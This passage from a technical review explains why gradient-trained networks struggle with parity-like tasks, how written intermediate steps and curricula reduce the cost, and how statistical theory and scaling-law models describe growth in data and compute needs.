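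A flat loss curve is therefore weak evidence that training has stopped making progress. It is also no evidence that the loss is about to drop, because the flat stretch lengthens quickly with $k$. Barak and colleagues also found that the exponent got worse on larger problems, and that beyond a certain width, wider networks did not learn in fewer steps.

### Algebra, batch size and starting weights

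A computer can solve the same parity problem quickly by another method. Write each bit as 0 or 1, and let $v_i$ be 1 if bit $i$ is relevant. Every example then gives a linear equation,

$$v_1x_1 + v_2x_2 + \dots + v_dx_d = y \pmod 2,$$

and slightly more than $d$ random examples are usually enough to solve for all the $v_i$. Gaussian elimination, the standard method for systems of linear equations, does this in about $d^3$ operations, or a million for $d = 100$. It works because every equation is exactly right. If even a small proportion of the labels are wrong, Barak and colleagues note, theorists believe that every method needs $n^{\Omega(k)}$ steps, and several cryptographic schemes rely on that belief.

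Gradient training can even carry out the algebra. Abbe and Sandon (2020), in *Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning*, proved that SGD on a specially built network can learn any class of rules that some polynomial-time method can learn from examples. The starting weights make the network a general-purpose computer that runs the other method on the examples as they arrive. The same starting weights work for every rule in the class, and the construction tolerates modest noise in the gradients.

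It depends on SGD seeing one example at a time. The gradient from a single example reflects that example's exact label, whereas averaging over a large batch leaves little more than the tiny correlations in the variance theorem. For batches of $m$ examples and gradient noise of size $\sigma$, Abbe and Sandon prove that

$$\text{error rate} \ge \frac{1}{2} - \frac{J}{\sigma}\left(\frac{1}{m} + \rho\right)^{1/4}.$$

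Here $\rho$ is the average squared correlation between two candidate rules, which is $2^{-d}$ for parities, and $J$ measures how much gradient the run would accumulate on random labels. With very large batches the error rate stays near one half, the level of guessing, but with $m = 1$ the bound rules out nothing. *On the Power of Differentiable Learning versus PAC and SQ Learning* (2021) shows that when the error from limited gradient precision is large compared with the sampling error $1/\sqrt{m}$, training on batches is no more powerful than learning from statistical queries.

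Developers do not start from weights like these, so the universality result offers no practical way to learn parities. But it does mean that any proof that SGD fails has to restrict the starting weights, the batch size or the precision.

Starting weights matter even when there is only one rule to learn. The full parity, which depends on every bit, is a single candidate, so the variance theorem puts no limit on learning it. Standard networks still fail to learn it in practice. Shoshani and Shamir (2025), in *Hardness of Learning Fixed Parities with Neural Networks*, explain this failure for networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units and random Gaussian starting weights, trained by gradient descent with added noise. For almost all such weights, each unit's correlation with a parity on $|S|$ bits is exponentially small in $|S|$, so training is little more than a random walk.

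The constants in their theorem are too weak to explain failures at $d = 30$. The bound on the probability that the theorem's conclusion fails includes the term $(T+2)e^{-|S|/18}$, where $T$ is the number of steps. For a parity on 30 bits, this term exceeds 1 by the fourth step. The guarantee becomes useful only for parities on hundreds of bits, and the evidence that gradient descent fails on smaller ones is experimental.

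*Learning High-Degree Parities* (Abbe, Cornacchia and colleagues, 2024) showed that SGD can learn the full parity in polynomial time if every weight into the hidden units starts at +1 or −1 at random. Each hidden unit's weighted sum then determines how many input bits disagree with its weights. Whether that number is odd or even gives the parity of the input, up to a sign that is fixed for each unit, so the output layer only has to combine this information. SGD still succeeds if Gaussian noise of size about $1/d$ is added to these weights, but a standard version of gradient descent fails if the weights are fully Gaussian.

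### Staircases and leaps

Parities are hard for SGD because they give no credit for finding part of the answer. A rule can contain a large parity and still be easy if it also contains smaller pieces that lead up to it. Compare two rules that depend on the same four bits out of $d$:

$$h_1 = z_1 + z_1z_2 + z_1z_2z_3 + z_1z_2z_3z_4, \qquad h_2 = z_1z_2z_3z_4.$$

In $h_1$, the bit $z_1$ correlates with the answer by itself, so gradient descent finds it early. Once the network responds to $z_1$, the term $z_1z_2$ makes $z_2$ easier to find, and the later terms do the same for $z_3$ and $z_4$. Theorists call such a rule a staircase. To learn $h_2$, however, the network must find all four bits at once.

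Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz (2023), in *SGD learning on neural networks*, measure the difference by what they call leap complexity. For any ordering of a rule's terms, we can find the largest number of new variables that a single term introduces. The rule's leap is the smallest value of this number over all orderings. It is 1 for $h_1$, 4 for $h_2$ and 3 for $z_1 + z_1z_2z_3z_4$.

They conjecture that a standard network learns almost any rule with leap $L$ in about

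$$d^{\max(L-1,\,1)}$$

steps of SGD, each on a new example. For $d = 100$ this gives roughly 100 steps for $h_1$ and a million for $h_2$, leaving out constant and logarithmic factors. They proved a version for Gaussian inputs and two-layer networks, under technical restrictions on the training. The conjecture assumes that the inputs are independent and that only a few of them matter.

In one of their experiments, the input had 100 bits and the rule had terms of 1, 5, 9 and 14 bits, each containing the one before. SGD learned the terms in that order, with long plateaus between them. The largest leap was 5, from 9 bits to 14, for which the formula gives about $100^4 = 10^8$ steps. For the 14-bit parity alone, it would give $10^{26}$. The number of steps grows exponentially with the leap, which can be small even when the rule has many relevant bits.

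Some ordinary targets have small leaps. *Gradient Descent on Two ReLU Neurons* (2026) proves that the sum of two ReLU units, each responding to a different direction in the input, has a leap of 2. A network trained to copy this sum first learns the direction halfway between the two, which gives a strong signal, and later uses a weaker signal to separate them.

Size and degree are therefore poor guides to difficulty. *The Conflict Between Logic and Memory* (2026) points out that a network can succeed on the second or third stage of a composite task by using simpler parts that already predict the answer. In a strict parity, no smaller set of bits predicts the answer. A test of whether a network can handle complex interactions has to exclude such simpler predictors.

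### How far natural tasks resemble parities

Deep learning's success is evidence that most useful tasks are unlike random parities. Furman and colleagues argue that practical targets must have some structure that worst-case targets lack, and that a good theory of deep learning would identify it. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains that cryptographic hardness results for shallow networks, like the worst-case theorems in the previous section, show only that some assumption about the data is necessary.

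Partial credit may be the missing structure. *When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?* (2026) examines training in which a model chooses a series of operations and receives a reward if the final answer is right. Learning parities again takes exponential time. The paper contrasts parities with problems in which each correct choice raises the chance of a correct answer, and suggests that these are a better model of standard reasoning tasks. This is an assumption, though a reasonable one for much of mathematics and programming, where a partly correct method often gets some cases right.

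Parities also occur outside theory, for example in the game of Nim. Players take turns removing counters from heaps, and whoever takes the last one wins. To tell whether a position is winning, a player writes the heap sizes in binary and checks whether each column has an even number of ones. Zhou and Riis (2023), in *Exploring Parity Challenges in Reinforcement Learning through Curriculum Learning with Noisy Labels*, note that some chess and Go positions also involve parity. A program can usually find the best move in those positions by searching ahead, without learning the parity rule, but this does not work for Nim on large boards.

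Learning from self-play adds another difficulty, because the program labels every position the winner passed through as good, including some that were losing. Zhou and Riis simulated this by training networks on parity with some incorrect labels. On strings of 100 bits, error rates above 5 per cent impeded learning.

Their account also shows how much the mix of training examples matters. In a challenge set by OpenAI, a network that reads bits one at a time failed to learn parity from 100,000 random strings of 50 bits. It succeeded when the strings varied in length from 1 to 50. The short strings were easy, and what the network learned from them carried over to the long ones.

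*Unlearnable phases of matter* (2026) finds parity-type hardness in probability distributions that describe states of matter. One example is the uniform distribution over all strings of $n$ bits, each ±1, whose product is +1. Any smaller group of bits looks completely random, and the paper argues that a learner restricted to statistical queries needs close to $2^n$ queries. The argument assumes that all the disguised versions of this distribution are equally hard for a randomly initialised network to learn.

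These examples show that large leaps occur in real problems, but not how common they are. Barak and colleagues left open how much language processing and program writing involve parity-like searches. Leap complexity as it stands cannot answer this question, because it applies to independent inputs and the words of a text depend heavily on one another. Natural data also often includes intermediate results, such as the lines of a calculation, which can replace one large leap with several small ones.

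## How intermediate steps remove an exponential cost

Extra supervision can make a parity-like task easy without any change to the network. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues showed this with small black-and-white images, each containing one straight line at a random position and angle. An image counts as +1 if its line slopes upwards and −1 if it slopes downwards. Each example is a tuple of $k$ images, and its label is the product of their values, which gives the parity of the number of downward slopes.

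The network had two parts. An image network scored each image separately, and a second network combined the scores into an answer. End-to-end training used only the error in the final answer, while decomposed training also used the error in each image's score, which required a slope label for every image. End-to-end training ran for 20,000 SGD steps. It worked with one or two images but failed completely with three or more. Decomposed training ran for only 2,500 steps and quickly found a good solution for every number of images tested.

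Each half of the task is easy by itself, but the label gives no information about one slope without information about the others. If the untrained image network's scores have a correlation of 0.1 with the true slopes, the product of three scores has a correlation of only 0.001 with the label. Distinguishing that from chance takes about a million examples.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues proved a version of this for idealised images with $d$ random Gaussian pixels, in which a weighted sum of the pixels determines the slope. The variance of the gradient between candidate rules is at most

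$$G^2 \cdot O\!\left(\sqrt{\frac{k \log d}{d}}\right)^{k}.$$

For their 784-pixel images, leaving out the unknown constant, this is about 9 per cent of $G^2$ for one image and 0.4 per cent for three. That fall is steep but hardly enough to explain total failure. Stronger evidence comes from the real network, where they measured the ratio of the squared size of the average learning signal to its variance across examples. With three or more images, the ratio was so close to zero that sampling noise and rounding error could hide the signal. These measurements suggest that uninformative gradients caused the failure, rather than the local minima blamed by researchers who had earlier run a similar experiment.

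### Parity with its steps written out

A language model can produce intermediate results itself by writing out steps, called a chain of thought, before its answer. *Transformers Provably Solve Parity Efficiently with Chain of Thought* (Kim and Suzuki, 2024) studies the effect of supervising these steps during training. The task is to learn the parity of $k$ hidden bits out of $d$. The chain multiplies the relevant bits in pairs, then multiplies those products in pairs, and so on until one value is left. For eight bits this takes four products, then two, then one. In general, the chain computes $k-1$ two-bit parities, arranged in a tree with $\log_2 k$ levels.

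The intermediate steps shrink the search. Without them, a learner with $d = 64$ and $k = 32$ faces about $1.8 \times 10^{18}$ possible subsets and gets no credit for one that is nearly correct. With them, it has 31 small problems, and in each it must find which two earlier values multiply to give the next, from at most 4,371 pairs. The right pair matches the step in every example and a wrong pair matches in about half of them, so the learner gets credit for every right pair it finds.

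Kim and Suzuki proved that a one-layer transformer can exploit this in a single gradient step, given somewhat more than $d^2$ examples. The transformer's attention layer learns how much weight to give each earlier position, and a fixed layer then turns the average of two bits into their product. During training, the model receives the correct earlier steps when it predicts the next one, which is called teacher forcing. All positions start with equal weight, and the gradient for a step $x_m$ contains averages over the $n$ examples of products such as $x_m x_\alpha x_\beta$. This product is 1 in every example if $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are the right pair, while for other pairs the average is typically about $1/\sqrt{n}$. The gradient step therefore raises the weights on the right two positions and barely changes the rest.

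They also proved a lower bound for training without intermediate steps when $k$ grows in proportion to $d$. With exponentially many examples, gradient descent needs exponentially many updates, as in the parity theorems of the previous section. The proven gap is much smaller with polynomially many examples. Even with $d^{15}$ examples, the theorem shows only that gradient descent needs about $d$ updates, compared with one when the intermediate steps are supervised. The theorem also lets an adversary choose the small errors in the gradients. The evidence that learning parity without intermediate steps is infeasible on realistic amounts of data is therefore partly experimental.

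Teacher forcing doesn't help when the model is in use, because the model must build on its own steps, including the wrong ones. Kim and Suzuki proved that $\log_2 k$ updates are enough without teacher forcing if a filter blanks out later steps until the earlier levels are reliable. The loss still compares every step with its true value. In experiments with 32 relevant bits out of 64 and 100,000 examples, training on the final answer alone failed. Supervising the steps without teacher forcing or the filter reduced the error on the steps, but the final answer was never more accurate than guessing, because the last product is useless until every level below it is right. Adding either teacher forcing or the filter solved the problem.

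However, the trainer must already know the hidden subset to write these steps, and that subset is what the model is supposed to learn. By contrast, a person can supply the slope labels by looking at one image at a time.

### The globality barrier

Parity is an example of a task in which no small part of the input carries any information about the answer. *How Far Can Transformers Reason?* (Abbe, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) proposes a general measure of this property, the globality degree. It is the smallest number of input tokens that together carry noticeable information about the answer, when the learner is also given how often each token occurs in the input. "Noticeable" means at least $1/n^c$ for some constant $c$, where $n$ is the length of the input. Unlike leap complexity, the globality degree does not require the inputs to be independent, so it can in principle apply to text.

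Abbe and colleagues' main example is a puzzle about graphs. The input lists the links between $2n$ points, which form either one large loop or two loops of $n$ points each. The task is to decide whether two given points are connected. Any $n-1$ links look the same in both cases, so the globality is at least $n$. They trained transformers with 10, 25 and 85 million parameters on this puzzle, and the training time grew roughly exponentially with $n$. The smallest model failed to learn loops of seven or more points in 100,000 steps of 512 fresh examples each.

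They conjecture that an ordinary transformer with random starting weights can efficiently learn to beat guessing if and only if the globality stays constant as the input grows. They prove only that learning fails at high globality, and only for a variant of the puzzle with either one loop or three. The proof assumes training uses limited-precision gradients averaged over all possible inputs.

Abbe and colleagues conjecture that high-globality tasks remain out of reach for a transformer that may write whatever it likes before answering, if training judges only the answer. They again have a proof for the three-loop variant. Supervising the intermediate steps does help. If the model learns to write the running product of the relevant bits, each step of a parity depends on two earlier tokens, and the globality drops to 2. If it learns to trace a path around the loop, the globality of the puzzle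 drops to 3, and transformers learn it easily.

A model trained on correct intermediate steps can still fail to learn the general rule. Abbe and colleagues trained a transformer on puzzles with 24 points in which it had to trace a path six links long. It soon made no errors on these, but it failed when the path was twelve links long. They fixed this by making the model ignore all its working except the latest step, so that it had to learn one operation and repeat it. With this change, models trained on parities of up to 30 bits could handle 50 to 55 bits, and models trained on ten-digit additions could handle 18 digits.

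*A Sharper Picture of Generalization in Transformers* (Lintilhac and Shaikh, 2026) bounds the final error on the full parity of $T$ bits for a learner that fits its training data with small weights and low sharpness, meaning that slight changes to the weights hardly raise the loss. The bound grows in proportion to $T$ if the data includes the running parity after each bit, but exponentially if the data includes only the final parity. Both bounds are proven, but they are upper limits, so they do not show that a learner without steps would do so badly. They also assume that training finds a suitable solution, and Shoshani and Shamir's result on full parities gives reason to doubt that it would without steps. In the paper's experiments, on sums of parities, training converged with at most five bits per parity.

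Written steps take computation every time a model runs, so developers would like to shorten them. Li, Li and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Chain Of Thought Compression* that if a step depends jointly on $r$ of the $m$ tokens before it, the learning signal shrinks as $m^{-r}$ and the number of examples required grows as $m^{2(r-1)}$. Shortening the steps by replacing two levels of two-bit products with one four-bit product raises $r$ from 2 to 4. For $m = 100$, ignoring constants, the requirement rises from ten thousand examples to a trillion. Li and colleagues avoided this by training the model's hidden states to match the written steps. Their compressed model ran 54.4 times faster with similar accuracy, but its training still required the written steps.

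### Rewarding only final answers

Much of the text used in pretraining contains steps that people wrote for one another, such as worked solutions and proofs. Where no such text exists, a developer can use reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model writes its own steps and receives a reward if the final answer is right.

The difficulty is that correct chains may be very rare. Suppose a problem takes 20 steps and the model gets each one right half the time. If the errors are independent and the model never recovers from one, it succeeds with probability

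$$\left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^{20} = \frac{1}{1{,}048{,}576},$$

or about once in a million attempts. In the simplest kind of RL, an attempt that earns no reward changes nothing, so the model would learn almost nothing from the other million. Better odds on each step change the picture:

| Chance of getting each step right | Attempts per success, 20 steps | Attempts per success, 40 steps |
|---|---|---|
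| 50% | 1,048,576 | $1.1 \times 10^{12}$ |
| 70% | 1,253 | 1.6 million |
| 90% | 8.2 | 68 |
| 95% | 2.8 | 7.8 |

Pretraining therefore matters a great deal, because a model that starts out getting each step right 90 per cent of the time succeeds often enough to learn from its successes, and each improvement makes further successes more common. The expected number of attempts per success still grows exponentially with the number of steps, but each step multiplies it by 1.11 instead of 2. At 90 per cent, a problem would need about 132 steps before the chance of success again fell to one in a million.

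Rewards for partial progress have a larger effect. If the model with 50 per cent accuracy per step were rewarded after each correct step, it would need two attempts per step on average, or 40 for all 20 steps, assuming one success is enough to learn a step.

*Provable Sample Efficiency of Curriculum Post-Training for Transformer Reasoning* (Bu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) proves a more careful version. The base model chooses each step at random from about $d$ options, so it finds a correct chain of $k$ steps, and stops in the right place, with probability about $1/d^{k+1}$. Training with rewards for only the final answer then takes at least about $d^{2k+2}$ samples. The exponent doubles because wrong chains also earn rewards. In a parity problem, a chain that uses the wrong bits still gives the right answer half the time, so training has to detect a slight excess over one half. Detecting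 an excess of size $\delta$ takes about $1/\delta^2$ samples.

Training in stages takes at most about $(k+1)d^2$ samples. One schedule rewards short chains first and then lengthens them. Another gives the model most of a correct solution as a hint and shortens the hint at each stage. When Bu and colleagues tested both on the parity of three bits out of eight, each schedule needed 76 samples and direct training needed 1,600,076. Their theorem for direct training applies to a single large update and does not cover methods that combine examples, such as Gaussian elimination. *RL for Reasoning by Adaptively Revealing Rationales* (2025) describes a refinement that adjusts the hint's length for each example. All these schedules need more than final answers, because lengthening the chain requires a check on each partial result and hints require a correct solution.

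### Learning from easier problems

Training on final answers alone is sometimes enough, if some of the problems are easy. *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason, but Only With the Right Data* (Ran-Milo, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) studies a puzzle with two chains of $n$ points. The model starts at a point on one chain and must name that chain's last point, and it may write down other points on the way. A problem is easy if the starting point is near the end of the chain. The paper assumes that the model is already slightly more likely to move forwards along a chain than backwards.

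If a fixed share of the training problems are within a few steps of the end, the model learns to follow the chain in time proportional to $n^2$ and can then solve problems of any length. If every problem requires at least a fixed fraction of $n$ steps, the model's behaviour barely changes for a time exponential in $n$. An untrained model on a long chain will almost certainly jump to the wrong place, after which it is equally likely to finish on either chain, so the reward carries almost no information about whether any particular step was good.

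These theorems are about a very simple transformer trained with exact gradients, but Ran-Milo and colleagues saw the same pattern in a real language model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. They trained it with RL on systems of arithmetic equations and tested it on problems of complexity 15. Accuracy was 52.9 per cent after training only on problems of that complexity and 96.2 per cent after training on an even mixture of complexities from 1 to 15. A mixture that stopped at 10 still gave 91.6 per cent, although all its problems were easier than the test problems. Training only on very easy problems also failed. The experiment supports the mechanism, but it covers one kind of task and doesn't show how general the mechanism is.

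The gaps between levels of difficulty also affect training. *On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics* (Huang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) analyses problems that require $L$ operations in sequence, for a model that can already carry out each operation but does not know which one comes next. Beyond a critical length, the gradient from final-answer rewards is exponentially small in $L$, whereas supervising each step still works. Training on a mixture of lengths restores progress. If each length is at most a constant multiple of the one before, skill at one length makes the next learnable before training stalls. Larger jumps produce long plateaus followed by sudden improvement. Huang and colleagues saw similar behaviour when they trained a model with RL to multiply numbers of different lengths. When the gaps were large, accuracy on the longer numbers stayed flat for long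 periods and sometimes never rose.

These successes don't contradict Abbe and colleagues' theorem on unsupervised working, because the theorem is about a transformer that starts from random weights and sees only hard instances. The models here start with some of the required skills and also train on easier problems.

### Tasks with no known decomposition

If people can already do a task in steps, the exponential lower bounds are weak evidence that a network can't learn it. The difficulty is then in obtaining either the steps themselves, a way to check partial results, or a series of easier problems. For school mathematics and routine programming, much of this already exists.

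A hidden parity on ten bits out of 100 offers no such help, because nobody can write or check the intermediate products without knowing the subset, and every example is equally hard. A model could still avoid the exponential cost by using Gaussian elimination, whose steps it can learn from textbooks, but only if all the labels are correct. This method breaks the search for the rule into steps, whereas a chain of thought breaks up the rule itself.

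Training requirements can therefore still grow exponentially for tasks where nobody has a method, easier versions do not lead up to the hard one, and a pretrained model almost never succeeds by chance. Even on unsolved research problems that look like this from the outside, researchers often make partial progress through special cases, weaker results or experiments that partly work. A developer who can recognise such progress can reward it.

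## Statistical theory of how data needs grow with a task's dimension

A few dozen examples are enough to determine a sparse parity, but finding it is hard. Other tasks need enormous numbers of examples even if training always finds the best fit, because too many different functions fit a small sample. This statistical error affects every learning method.

### The curse of dimensionality

Suppose a learner must estimate an unknown function of $d$ numerical inputs from $n$ noisy examples, knowing only that the function is smooth. Smoothness lets it guess the output at a new point from nearby examples, so it needs examples near every point. If each input can take ten values, there are 100 combinations with two inputs and ten billion with ten inputs. Statisticians call this growth the curse of dimensionality.

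If the function has $s$ derivatives, the best squared error that any method can guarantee shrinks as

$$n^{-2s/(2s+d)}, \qquad \text{so halving it takes } 2^{\,1+d/2s} \text{ times the data.}$$

With $s = 1$, that is 64 times the data at $d = 10$ and $2^{51}$ (about two quadrillion) times at $d = 100$. The data requirement grows exponentially with the dimension, but for any fixed dimension it is only a power law in the accuracy, so a high-dimensional task looks like one with steeply diminishing returns.

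The formula describes the hardest function of a given smoothness, and most functions of interest may be easier. Extra smoothness alone greatly reduces the data needed. For a function with 100 inputs and 50 derivatives, halving the error takes four times the data.

### Why networks can need less data

One reason is that real data fills very little of the space of possible inputs. Almost no random arrangements of 784 pixels look like a handwritten digit, and those that do differ in a limited number of ways, such as slant and thickness. The intrinsic dimension of the data is the number of independent ways it varies. Nakada and Imaizumi (2019), in *Adaptive Approximation and Generalization of Deep Neural Network with Intrinsic Dimensionality*, proved that for neural networks this number can replace the number of inputs in the formula. They cover the data with small cubes and build a sub-network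 for each one. The number of cubes depends on the intrinsic dimension, even if the data lies on a jagged, fractal set.

They also estimated the intrinsic dimension of two standard image collections. Three methods gave 13, 29 and 37 for the handwritten digits of MNIST, and 9, 26 and 28 for the small photographs of CIFAR-10. These are far below the number of pixels, but with $s = 1$, halving the error still takes about 180 times the data at dimension 13 and 740,000 times at dimension 37. The theorem is of little use for absolute numbers, because its bound on the size of the network includes the number of inputs raised to the power of the intrinsic dimension, which is around $10^{87}$ for 784 pixels and dimension 30.

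A function can also be simple because of how it is built. *Estimation of a function of low local dimensionality by deep neural networks* (2019) describes results for functions built in stages from parts that each take only a few inputs, and gives the rate for networks as the same formula with $d$ replaced by the number of inputs to each part. If a function of 100 inputs combines them in pairs, then combines the results in pairs, halving the error when $s = 1$ takes four times the data instead of $2^{51}$ times.

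The product of 100 inputs has this structure, and when the inputs are ±1, the product is a parity. Learning such a target therefore requires little data, although gradient descent can take exponential time to do it.

These results concern average error. *Mitigating the Curse of Dimensionality in Uniform Convergence of Deep Neural Networks* (2026) proves that a ReLU network's largest error at any single point can shrink as slowly as $n^{-1/(d+1)}$, however smooth the target is. At that rate, halving the error when $d = 10$ would take 2,048 times the data. A model can therefore have a low average error and still be badly wrong in a few places. Networks built from smooth units avoid this slow rate when the target has a suitable structure.

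Networks can need even less data if they learn features suited to the target. *Mitigating the Curse of Detail* (Rubin, Davidovich and Ringel, 2025) studies a target that is a cubic function of one hidden direction among $d$ inputs. A network with fixed random features needs about $d^3$ examples, because it must allow for every cubic combination of the inputs. If some units can instead align with the hidden direction, about $d$ examples are enough, though deeper networks also need widths that grow in proportion to $d$. For $d = 100$, ignoring constants, this reduces the requirement from a million examples to a hundred.

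Rubin and colleagues start from the probability that a network with randomly drawn weights already resembles the target. If that probability is $e^{-E}$, training needs on the order of $E$ examples to overcome those odds. They estimate $E$ by comparing a few ways the units might organise themselves and choosing the most probable. The predicted growth in data needs matched experiments on small networks with two and three layers and on a single attention layer. The method is a heuristic and applies to networks trained until they reach equilibrium. This can take a very long time, so a task that needs little data may still need a lot of computation.

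### Why loss follows a power law

The same geometry may explain scaling laws. Sharma and Kaplan (2020), in *A Neural Scaling Law from the Dimension of the Data Manifold*, suppose that a network divides the surface on which the data lies (the "data manifold") into small regions and fits a simple function in each. With $N$ parameters it can manage about $N$ regions, so on a $d$-dimensional surface each region has a width of about $N^{-1/d}$. ReLU networks fit a flat piece in each region. The error of a flat piece grows as the square of the width, and the loss grows as the square of the error, which gives

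$$L \propto N^{-4/d}.$$

They tested this by training "student" networks to copy random "teacher" networks with 2 to 19 inputs. They estimated $d$ separately, from the distances between neighbouring points in the students' last hidden layer, and the estimate closely matched the value implied by the scaling exponent. When a teacher was the sum of a function of three inputs and a function of six others, the exponent reflected the six-input function rather than all nine inputs. The theory also fitted an image classifier trained on CIFAR-10 well.

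For language models, the dimension implied by the theory did not match the measured one. Their loss falls as a power law in parameter count with an exponent of about 0.076, which implies a dimension of 53, but Sharma and Kaplan measured at least 90 in a small GPT-2 model. The theory allows the measured dimension to be higher than the implied one, because a target with special structure can be easier to learn than its dimension suggests. The measurement is also unreliable above about 20 dimensions. Even so, the theory has no confirmed prediction for language.

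*Explaining Neural Scaling Laws* (Bahri, Dyer and colleagues, 2021) extended the argument to data. The distance from a new point to the nearest of $D$ training examples shrinks as $D^{-1/d}$, so the loss should fall with data under the same kind of exponent as with parameters. The paper also identified a faster regime, in which the network is small and data is plentiful. There, the gap between the network's loss and the loss it would reach with unlimited data shrinks as $1/D$, whatever the task. Experiments confirmed this rate on many datasets, but it describes how quickly a small network stops improving. Most practical training takes place in the slower regime, where the predicted link with dimension held for student networks trained to imitate teacher networks but was less clear for standard image datasets. Merging the categories of an image dataset left the exponent unchanged, while adding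 noise to the images changed it, which suggests that the exponent depends more on the inputs than on the labels.

A rival account does without geometry. Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, suppose that a network learns separate skills or facts, each of which it either has or lacks, and that it learns the most frequently useful ones first. Let the $k$th most common skill be needed with probability proportional to $k^{-(\alpha+1)}$. A network with the first $n$ skills still fails on the rarer ones, and adding up their probabilities gives

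$$L - L_\infty \propto n^{-\alpha},$$

where $L_\infty$ is the loss that would remain after learning every skill. If each skill takes up the same number of parameters, the loss falls with parameters at exponent $\alpha$. If each skill needs a fixed number of relevant examples, a skill half as common needs twice the data, and the exponent for data is $\alpha/(\alpha+1)$.

Michaud and colleagues tested this on a mixture of 500 parity problems, each depending on three of 100 bits. The problems' frequencies followed a power law with $\alpha = 0.4$. The network learned each problem suddenly, generally the common ones first, but these abrupt gains averaged out to a smooth fall in loss at about the predicted rates.

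The evidence from language models is weaker. In the Pythia family, whose models range from 19 million to 6.4 billion parameters, the loss on some tokens dropped abruptly at one model size, but on most tokens it fell over several sizes. Michaud and colleagues suggest that this is because most predictions draw on many skills. They may be right, but this explanation makes the theory harder to refute. The predicted relation between the exponents is also doubtful. The theory predicts a smaller exponent for data than for parameters, whereas Sharma and Kaplan note that the measured exponent for data is usually slightly larger. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) likewise reports that the theory predicts the parameter exponent well but usually underestimates the training-step exponent.

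Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026), in *Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the statistics of natural language*, predicted data exponents for language models from measurements of the text. Their argument combines two facts about language:

- The correlation between two tokens weakens with the distance $n$ between them, as $n^{-\beta}$. In a sample of $P$ tokens, random noise hides correlations smaller than about $P^{-1/2}$, so a model can only learn to use context up to a distance of about $P^{1/(2\beta)}$.
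- Longer context makes the next token easier to predict. The uncertainty that more context could still remove falls as $n^{-\gamma}$.

Together these give a loss that falls towards its floor as $P^{-\gamma/(2\beta)}$. For TinyStories, a collection of simple stories written by AI, the measured values $\gamma = 0.325$ and $\beta = 0.88$ predict an exponent of 0.185. For a collection of Wikipedia articles, the predicted exponent was 0.141. Halving the loss above the floor would then take about 42 times the data for TinyStories and 136 times for Wikipedia. Both predicted exponents agreed with the learning curves of small transformers, without being fitted to them.

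This is the most direct success so far, but the usable context in these experiments reached only a few tens of tokens, while current models accept more than 100,000. The theory also assumes that a model quickly learns to use whatever context its data supports, an assumption that Cagnetta and colleagues expect to fail for shallow networks. They leave open the possibility that some undiscovered design has a better exponent, so the result does not show that the exponent is a fixed property of language.

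Theorists also disagree about whether the power law in the loss has to come from power laws in the text. *From Zipf's Law to Neural Scaling through Heaps' Law and Hilberg's Hypothesis* (2025) derives the loss power law from Zipf's law, under which a word's frequency is roughly inversely proportional to its rank. Each step of the derivation requires an explicit assumption. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) found power-law scaling even in models trained on random walks through graphs, where the data had no built-in power law. A good fit to a power law is therefore weak evidence for any one explanation.

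### The forecast that computing costs would halt progress

*The Computational Limits of Deep Learning* (Thompson, Greenewald and colleagues, 2020) uses statistical theory to forecast how much compute better performance requires. The argument is that statistical error usually falls no faster than $1/\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the number of training examples, so halving the error takes at least four times the data. If the number of parameters grows in proportion to the data, it also rises at least fourfold. Training compute is proportional to the product of the two, so it rises at least 16-fold. If performance is defined as the inverse of error, compute grows at least as the fourth power of performance.

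This rough calculation is not a lower bound for every task. With noise-free labels, for instance, a classifier's error can fall as fast as $1/n$, and compute would then grow only as the square of performance. But a rate of $1/\sqrt{n}$ is optimistic for a high-dimensional target that is not very smooth.

Thompson and colleagues then examined 1,058 research papers to see how error had fallen with compute in practice. For the ImageNet photographs, compute had grown as roughly the ninth power of performance (95 per cent confidence interval 7 to 13.9), so halving the error would take about 512 times the compute. A cruder measure based on the hardware used gave a power of about 14 for ImageNet, 7.7 for question answering, and around 50 for object detection, translation and the recognition of names in text.

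They extended these trends to lower error rates. An exponential curve fitted the data about as well as a power law, so they gave both projections.

| Benchmark | Error in 2020 | Target | Projected cost, power law | Projected cost, exponential |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD 1.1 (question answering) | 4.6% | 2% | $10^{7}$ dollars | $10^{15}$ dollars |
| ImageNet (image classification) | 11.5% | 5% | $10^{11}$ dollars | $10^{19}$ dollars |
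| MS COCO (object detection) | 46.7% | 30% | $10^{15}$ dollars | $10^{21}$ dollars |
| WMT 2014 (English–French translation) | 54.4% | 30% | $10^{15}$ dollars | $10^{22}$ dollars |

The gap between the last two columns shows how little the past data constrained the answer. Even among power laws, the estimates differ widely. Reaching 5 per cent error on ImageNet takes about 1,800 times the compute with a power of 9, and about 100,000 times with a power of 14. The regression also compared models of different designs, and compute explained only 43 per cent of the variation in ImageNet performance. If some of the test labels are wrong, the error rate has a floor, and a power law fitted near that floor will look steeper than the one for the error above it.

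Thompson and colleagues did not expect anyone to pay these sums, and concluded that deep learning would soon run into its computational limits unless researchers found much more efficient methods. That broad forecast has not come true so far, because budgets grew and methods improved. Training compute for leading language models has grown about 10,000-fold since 2020, according to Epoch AI's figures. If algorithms also became three times more efficient each year, as Forethought's figures suggest, effective compute grew several million-fold over six years. That exceeds the 100,000-fold increase projected for the ImageNet target, but not the billionfold increase projected for object detection. The projected compute for the SQuAD target, about $10^{24}$ FLOP, was a twentieth of what OpenAI used for GPT-4.

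These comparisons show that developers found far more compute and efficiency than the forecast's tone suggested. They do not test the individual curves, which would require knowing the resources needed to reach each target on its own benchmark.

### Can a better design change the exponent?

A better method might reduce training requirements by a constant factor or change the scaling exponent, which matters far more at large scale. In *Depth Improves Training-Time Scaling for Difficult Tasks in Deep Linear Networks*, Watanabe, Karakida and Teramae (2026) proved that depth can change the exponent in a simple case, the deep linear network, which multiplies its input by several matrices in turn. Such a network can represent only what a single matrix can, so any benefit from depth must come from how it learns.

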